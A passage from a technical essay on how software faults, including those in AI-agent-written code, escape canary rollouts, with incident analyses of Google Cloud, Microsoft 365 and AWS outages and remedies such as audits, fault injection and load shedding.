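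Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, tried to measure this kind of harm directly. The researchers, from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, built 100 tasks from 68 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an old version of a project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. The 233 days are the project's history, not the time the agents work, as Skylenage's *SWE-CI*, the dataset's own page, points out. Each task goes through up to 20 rounds:

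1. The benchmark runs the later version's tests on the current code.
2. One agent studies the failures and writes up to five requirements.
3. A second agent edits the code to meet them, and the next round starts from the result.

In an ordinary coding test, a clumsy repair and a clean one can earn the same mark. Here, a clumsy repair can get in the way of later rounds. After each round i, the researchers calculate aᵢ, the share of the gap between the two versions that the agents have closed. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. The overall score gives later rounds more weight when γ is above 1:

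score = Σ γⁱaᵢ ÷ Σ γⁱ

For example, an agent that closes 60%, 70% and then 80% of the gap averages 70%, as does one that closes 80%, 70% and then 60%. With γ set to 1.5, the first scores 73% and the second 67%.

A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout a task less than 25% of the time. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so more than half the time.

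These figures probably overstate how often agents would break a real product. The benchmark forbade the editing agent from running the tests, but most teams run tests before a merge. A broken test also counts against the model even if the model repairs it in the next round. Chen and colleagues give no figure for human developers, who also break tests while working.

The score also mixes skill at solving problems with skill at writing clean code, so a model that solves problems better will close more of the gap even if its code is messy. To isolate the effect of messy code, researchers could give the same agent the same next task in two codebases that other agents had left behind.

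In a separate comparison of finished tasks, code from all 20 models scored worse than human code on a maintainability index, which penalises complicated logic. Code from 15 of the models scored better than human code on surface style, such as naming and line length. A reviewer who skims could easily mistake tidy formatting for simple code.

Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company, with the largest gains among models released in 2026. The March results therefore probably understate what current models can do. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark has grown to 226 tasks.

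A team could use the same method on its own large changes. Before merging one, it could give an agent ten likely future requests, such as a new tax rate or a new payment method, and have the agent carry out each one on both the old code and the new. If the agent needs more attempts or breaks more tests on the new code, the change has probably made later work harder. The test takes extra computing time, delays the merge and depends on guessing the future requests well, but it lets the team compare how easily each version can be changed, which it can't do in production.

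### What it costs to find these faults

The simplest remedy for slow faults is a longer bake time. Extending it from one day to four would have exposed the 72-hour leak, but every harmless change would also wait four days, and four times as many rollouts would overlap. Watching for 30 days after release, as Gandalf does, avoids the delay but lets a fault reach everyone before it is detected.

The team can also make some slow faults appear sooner. If the leak grows with each request, replaying recorded traffic at ten times the normal rate makes the program run out of memory in about seven hours. This does not work for faults that depend on the calendar, such as an error in the monthly bill.

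To detect gradual changes in what customers do, a team can keep a holdout group, a small share of users who stay on the old behaviour for weeks or months after everyone else has the new one. A shop with 2 million customers might leave a new feature off for 1% of them. Comparing those 20,000 people with the rest is enough to detect a rise in monthly cancellations from 2% to about 2.3%. A one-day canary could not detect that rise, because few customers decide to leave on the first day.

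The holdout customers go without the feature, and engineers have to keep the old code path working. The comparison also gets less precise over time, because features that build on the new one cannot go to the holdout group. If a change has no flag, the holdout has to run an old version of the whole program. At ten merges a day, that version is 900 changes behind after 90 days, and someone has to add each security fix to it separately. The company might learn that the quarter's changes drove customers away, but not which change was responsible. Holdouts are useful for large features and for checking the overall effect of a new policy, such as reviewing less code, but they are impractical for most individual agent-written changes.

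The remedy for wrong records is a data audit, which checks stored data against a separate calculation. If 2% of new invoices have the wrong total, recalculating 100 invoices chosen at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If the fault affects only one invoice in 500, the sample must be about 1,000 invoices to have nearly the same chance. An audit delays no releases and needs no control group, so it is usually the easiest of these remedies to use for faults in money or records. But with a nightly audit, bad invoices can go out for most of a day before the audit runs. As in the store-credit example, the separate calculation must not rely on the same document as the agent.

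Canaries are poor at catching security holes, however long they run. Suppose an agent writes a new invoice page that does not check whether the invoice belongs to the person asking for it. Honest customers open only their own invoices, so the canary looks normal. A small canary also does little to limit the damage. If 1% of requests go to the new version at random, an attacker can keep requesting any customer's invoice and will reach the new version after about 100 attempts on average.

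A security scan could find this hole by signing in as one test customer and requesting another's invoices. Running the scan before the canary starts delays the release by minutes or hours, but running it only after release leaves the hole open until the scan finishes and someone reads the result. Teams still need to repeat scans after release, because researchers keep finding holes in libraries that are already in use. Each repeat brings more false alarms for engineers to investigate.

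## Faults that appear only under rare conditions

Health checks may miss a dormant fault during a rollout because it has no measurable effect until something triggers it. The trigger can be a rare kind of request, such as an order dated 29 February, or a rare state of the whole system, such as a shortage of servers at the busiest hour of the day. A busy service receives most rare kinds of request within days, but it can go months without entering a rare state.

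### Rare requests and rare states

Suppose a canary handles n requests and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). It falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. The clean run therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above

3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 after 100,000 canary requests without a failure. On a service with a billion requests a day, that is 30,000 failures a day.

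More requests lower this limit in proportion. A 1% canary on the same service handles 10 million requests in a day, and if none fail, the limit is about 300 failures a day after full rollout. But the limit applies only to requests like those in the canary. If one page gets 1,000 canary requests a day, a day without failures rules out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000 for that page.

The rule of three also assumes that nothing fails, but real services always have some errors. If the normal error rate is 0.1%, the formula for comparing a canary with a control gives a smallest detectable rise of about 44 in 100,000 for 100,000 requests in each group. That is nearly 15 times the rule of three's limit of 3 in 100,000. A team can reach the lower limit only by separately counting failures that the old version never has, such as a crash with a new error message.

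Extra traffic does not help with a rare state. Two billion requests over two quiet days show how the new version behaves on quiet days. If a condition arises at random once every D days on average, the chance that it arises during a rollout of T days is

1 − e^(−T/D)

| Length of rollout | Chance of meeting a condition that arises once in 120 days |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.7% |
| 5 days | 4.1% |
| 3 weeks | 16% |
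| 12 weeks | 50% |
| 1 year | 95% |

Extending every rollout from two days to three weeks would put more than ten times as many changes in rollout at once, and the team would still miss the condition five times out of six. Conditions that follow the calendar are easier to plan for. A rollout in March will miss the Black Friday sales, but the team knows when the sales are coming and can rehearse for them. A fault that someone designed to wait for a particular trigger would also pass a comparison on ordinary traffic.

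### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2025), engineers added code for extra quota checks on 29 May 2025 and released it region by region. The new code would run only in response to a new kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet, so it never ran during the rollout. The rollout showed that the rest of Service Control still worked, but it provided no evidence about the new checks, because n in the rule of three was zero.

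On 12 June, someone mistakenly added a quota policy with blank fields. Google copies quota policies to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to use a missing value, then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. This happened worldwide because every region had the same code and data.

Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had a kill switch, which was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, us-central1, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it.

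The code had a kill switch but no feature flag for turning it on gradually. Google says a flag would have let it catch the fault before production. This is only partly convincing, because the code crashed only when it read a policy with blank fields. If Google had turned the flag on in every region by 12 June without the code reading such a policy, the outage would have been just as large. The flag would have helped if the engineers had run the code on a few test policies, including one with blank fields, as they turned it on.

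Sending the policy to one region first would have confined the crash to that region, with or without a flag. Google has since promised to protect changes to critical programs with flags that are off by default, and to roll out global data gradually. A release system could also record which new lines of code ran during the canary, so the team would know if the canary had passed without running any of them.

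### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Unlike the fault at Google, which needed a single bad record, the fault that brought down Microsoft 365 on 12 November 2026 (13 November in Australia) needed several ordinary conditions to occur together.

The fault was in a fix for Microsoft's gateway servers, which pass users' connections on to services such as Exchange Online, the company's email system. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, wrote that the update went through the usual staged rollout over several weeks from July (ITPro, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). It then ran worldwide for more than three months without any observed problem.

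The fix caused lock contention. A lock lets only one part of a program use a shared resource at a time. Suppose each new connection holds a lock for 10 microseconds. A server can then accept at most 100,000 connections a second, however many processor cores it has. If each core can handle 4,000 a second, a server with 16 cores never reaches that limit. A server with 64 cores could otherwise handle 256,000, so under heavy load its connections queue for the lock and use up processor time and memory while they wait. Microsoft's load tests mostly used older machines with fewer cores, and a different mix of traffic, so they missed the fault.

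In its final report, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the fault: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams (its chat and meetings service), and the daily peak in North America. Microsoft says the combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. The times below come from two summaries of the report, El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, and from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

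| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | After a routing problem in the eastern US, Teams traffic moves automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
| 16:20 | Near the North American peak, the outage begins |
| 19:20 | Microsoft establishes that the problem is a lack of working servers and not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | A repair has reversed the July change on part of the gateway |
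| 16:10 | The main disruption ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had about 16% more work even before the Teams traffic arrived. Conditions like these can rarely coincide even if each is common. If capacity is low 10% of the time, Teams traffic has moved 5% of the time and the peak lasts six hours a day, all three occur together for about 11 hours a year, assuming they are independent.

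When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent its connections to the others, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive, and the rest would have had to carry at least five times their normal load. Traffic then moved to other regions, which spread the disruption around the world.

According to iTnews, Lamanna wrote that rollback, staged release and feature flags could not quickly undo a change that was several months old. Engineers had to build a new update that restored the earlier code. They took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. At first, waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they returned, so the engineers repaired large groups together, in some cases more than half a region.

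The preliminary report of 15 November and Lamanna's summary of it differ from the final report in three ways:

- Lamanna attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue the day before. The final report attributes it to planned maintenance. This matters because a company can postpone maintenance when another part of its system is in trouble.
- Early accounts put the share of unresponsive servers at over 80% of the whole gateway. The final figure of over 80% covers only North America.
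- Lamanna said that barriers between parts of the gateway failed because of a separate issue, which he did not describe. The final report explains how traffic spilled from North America into other regions.

The final report replaces the earlier one, so its version is the better guide.

Soon after the outage began, Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes, calling it "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this, but nothing published contradicts it. Google did not attribute its 2025 outage to AI-written code either.

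The disruption affected more than 70 countries. Some British hospitals cancelled operations and used paper records. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion, but such estimates depend heavily on how much delayed work people later caught up on. Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours, and the main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft extended the limit to 48 hours, which gave it time to clear the backlog. The company says no business messages were permanently lost, although some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired.

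### Failures that continue after the trigger has gone

When Microsoft's servers came back, they failed again because users' devices had kept trying to connect. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider class of failures that continue after their trigger has ended. These metastable failures persist because the overload creates more work.

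Suppose a database can answer 1,000 queries a second and receives 700. The program that sends them waits one second for each answer, then gives up and retries once. If the database stalls for ten seconds, thousands of queries are waiting when it resumes. It answers them in order, so each answer arrives after the program has stopped waiting, and the program sends every query twice. The database now receives 1,400 queries a second, and its queue keeps growing although the stall is over. It can recover on its own only if new queries fall below 500 a second, because each is sent twice and the database can answer only 1,000.

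A rollback would not end this failure, because the version that caused the stall may no longer be running. A small canary would not reveal the danger either. If 1% of machines send each query twice, the database receives 707 queries a second instead of 700.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them, and engineers often ended the failures by rejecting work.

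AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces an October 2025 failure to a race condition, a fault that occurs only when two processes act in a particular order. AWS keeps a list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many of its other services use. Two copies of a program were updating the list. One ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new list with an old one. The other was deleting old lists at that moment, and it deleted this one too, although it was now in use. As a result, DynamoDB's regional address no longer pointed to any servers.

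Engineers restored the database's address in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's virtual machines had lost contact with many of the physical servers they run on. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system. Virtual machines fully recovered more than 11 hours after the address was restored.

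### What a clean record can prove

Microsoft's July change ran on the whole network for more than three months, far longer than any normal rollout. Two papers from 1993 explain why even such a long record is weak evidence that a serious failure will not happen.

A common target for software that people's lives depend on, such as software for aircraft, is fewer than one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that no practical amount of testing can show that a program meets this target. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

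An online service can accept far more failures than an aircraft, but its team also has much less time to watch each version. To show with 95% confidence that a version causes fewer than one outage a year, the team would need to run it for three years without an outage. At ten merges a day, the team would have merged almost 11,000 other changes by then. Using more machines adds evidence only about faults that affect machines separately, such as a disk driver bug. If 10,000 machines run a new version for two days, the team has about 55 machine-years of evidence about those faults, but only two days of evidence about faults that depend on the state of the whole system.

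In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the problem in terms of prediction. If nobody knows anything about the failure rate except that the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After three months without a failure, the chance of another three without one is one in two. After a two-day rollout without a failure, the chance of a failure-free year is 0.5%.

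That is much too pessimistic for an ordinary code change, because companies also know that most changes never cause an outage. Suppose one change in 2,000 contains a dormant fault whose trigger arises once in 120 days. After two clean days, the chance that a particular change contains the fault falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 2,034. The rollout adds almost nothing to the confidence the company already had from its record with earlier changes. If people reviewed those earlier changes and nobody reviews the new ones, that record may no longer apply.

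### The stock of dormant faults

Little's law, which gave the number of changes partway through a rollout, also gives the number of dormant faults in production:

dormant faults = changes per year × share containing one × average years dormant

If a company merges 10,000 changes a year, one in 2,000 contains a dormant fault, and each fault stays dormant for a year on average, production has about five dormant faults at any time. About five become active each year, or one every ten weeks or so. If the company merges 50,000 changes a year at the same risk per change, it has about 25 dormant faults, and one becomes active about every two weeks.

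The increase takes time to appear. Suppose the company moves from 10,000 to 50,000 changes a year overnight, and each dormant fault is equally likely to become active on any day. The number of faults that become active rises from 2.5 in the six months before the change to about 4.6 in the six months after it, and eventually to 12.5 every six months. A company that judged a new policy on AI-written code after six months would have seen well under half the number of faults it should eventually expect in the same length of time.

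Faults can also combine, as they apparently did at Microsoft, where one problem made servers fail and another stopped the barriers from containing the failure. Five dormant faults can pair in ten ways, and 25 can pair in 300.

The rate of one in 2,000 is only an assumption. No published study measures how many dormant faults agent-written changes contain, and the studies of reverts and bug fixes could not have detected most of them. The number of dormant faults in a codebase also depends on how long code lasts. A team that replaces code often removes some dormant faults before the conditions that trigger them occur, though it may introduce others.

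### Whether models repeat the same mistake

The calculation treats faults as independent. But a coding agent that works on many services could leave the same fault in all of them, and a single trigger could then make them all fail at once. A company's backup systems may fail too if the same agent wrote them.

There is good evidence that a model repeats some mistakes. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) studied models' recommendations of software packages that do not exist. They reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. For 43% of the prompts, the same invented name appeared in every run, and for 39% it never reappeared. Most invented names came from just one of the 16 models tested, which suggests that using different models can help with this kind of mistake.

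Using different models helps less with other kinds of fault. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared how more than 350 models answered standard test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

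Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other. Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at two universities to write 27 separate programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. But one person usually works on a few services, whereas a company may use one model to write code for thousands.

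None of this evidence concerns dormant faults in production. An invented package usually fails as soon as someone tries to install it, and the test questions don't involve server load. Whether agents leave the same dormant fault across a company's services is an open question. A company could investigate by searching its other services for each dormant fault it finds and recording which model wrote each instance. Repeated mistakes also have an advantage, because once engineers understand the first instance, an agent can look for the rest.

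### Making the condition occur sooner

If a condition arises only once in 120 days, the team can create it deliberately, for example by leaving a field blank, delaying a response or switching off a machine. This is called fault injection. A test with one blank policy field would probably have exposed Google's fault in minutes.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides strong evidence for this method. The study examined 198 failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have found the fault in 58% of them. Agents can write many such tests quickly, but a person should choose some of the errors to inject, as with planted faults.

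Combinations of conditions are harder to test. Yuan and colleagues found that 90% of the failures needed no more than three events, so a team does not have to try every combination. But 20 conditions still form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testing the groups of three at an hour each would take almost seven weeks. A team cannot do this for each change, but it can run the tests continuously in the background on the current version.

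Exposing Microsoft's fault required a load test on the newest servers, with 14% of capacity missing and Teams traffic added. A laboratory rarely has enough modern machines to reproduce these conditions. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes a Facebook system that gradually steers real users' traffic towards one group of machines until the group nears its limit, then backs off if errors or delays grow. This tests the real hardware with the real mix of requests, at some risk to those users. It would be safer to run the test at a quiet hour, with engineers ready to move the traffic away.

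Suppose monthly tests can create the conditions that expose half of all dormant faults. Those faults then last about two weeks on average instead of a year. At 50,000 changes a year, the formula for the stock of dormant faults gives about 13 instead of 25. The tests don't expose the other half, so the team also needs ways to limit the damage those faults cause.

One such way is to put a flag on each new code path, but faults often stay dormant until after the flag has been removed. Keeping a flag on each of those 50,000 changes for a year would leave the team with nearly as many flags as DoorDash has, each with an old branch to maintain. Long-lived flags make more sense if they are limited to code that every request depends on, such as Service Control or Microsoft's connection handling. A long-lived flag might have shortened the 15 hours Microsoft took to reverse its change on part of the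 gateway, if the old branch still worked.

### Containing the failure

Isolation divides a service into partitions so that a failure in one cannot spread to the others. If a service has 20 equal partitions and a fault stops one, 5% of users lose the service. Microsoft's gateway has thousands of capacity units that were supposed to be isolated in this way. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company will make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams responds to failure. Some of the work will continue into 2027.

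Strictly isolating North America would probably have kept email working elsewhere in November, since the peak that triggered the fault was North American, but it would not have helped North American users. On other days, isolation prevents a partition that is short of servers from using its neighbours' machines, so each partition needs its own spares. Partitions also fail together if they share something that goes wrong, as Google's regions did when they all received the same policy.

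A backup system is safe only if it has room for the traffic it may receive, including when some of its own machines are out for maintenance. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that Microsoft moved some work to a backup sign-in system during the 2020 sign-in outage and later planned to extend that system to all its key services. In a 2026 outage, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier than Exchange Online because they could move to another gateway. But 15 hours before that outage, an automatic move by Teams had put extra load on Exchange Online's gateway.

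Load shedding means refusing some requests immediately so that the service can answer the rest in time. In the earlier example, the database could discard its old queue and then accept at most 900 queries a second. When 1,400 arrive, it refuses 500. The program retries only the refused queries, so the load falls to about 950 in the next round, then to about 740, then back to 700. The failure ends after a few seconds of refusals, whereas without load shedding it would continue until engineers stepped in.

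The limit has to reflect the servers' current capacity. Before July, Microsoft might have measured how many connections a new server could accept and set a limit slightly below that number. The faulty fix would then have lowered the servers' capacity, and they could have failed before reaching the limit. A rule based on how long connections wait would adjust automatically, because the wait grows as soon as a lock or anything else slows the server.

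Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* lists load shedding, geographic partitioning and faster recovery among the aims of Microsoft's repair programme. The company also plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse system health data. During the outage, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to agree on what was happening, so better tools could save time. Microsoft wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. This goal is ambitious, because in November the company needed three hours to establish that it had lost servers.

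Load-shedding code rarely runs, so, like Cloudflare's kill switch, it may contain a dormant fault. A team can reduce this risk by running it routinely, for example by refusing a small share of unimportant background requests for a few minutes each week. If the refusals cause errors elsewhere, the engineers can stop them and repair the fault while the service still has spare capacity.
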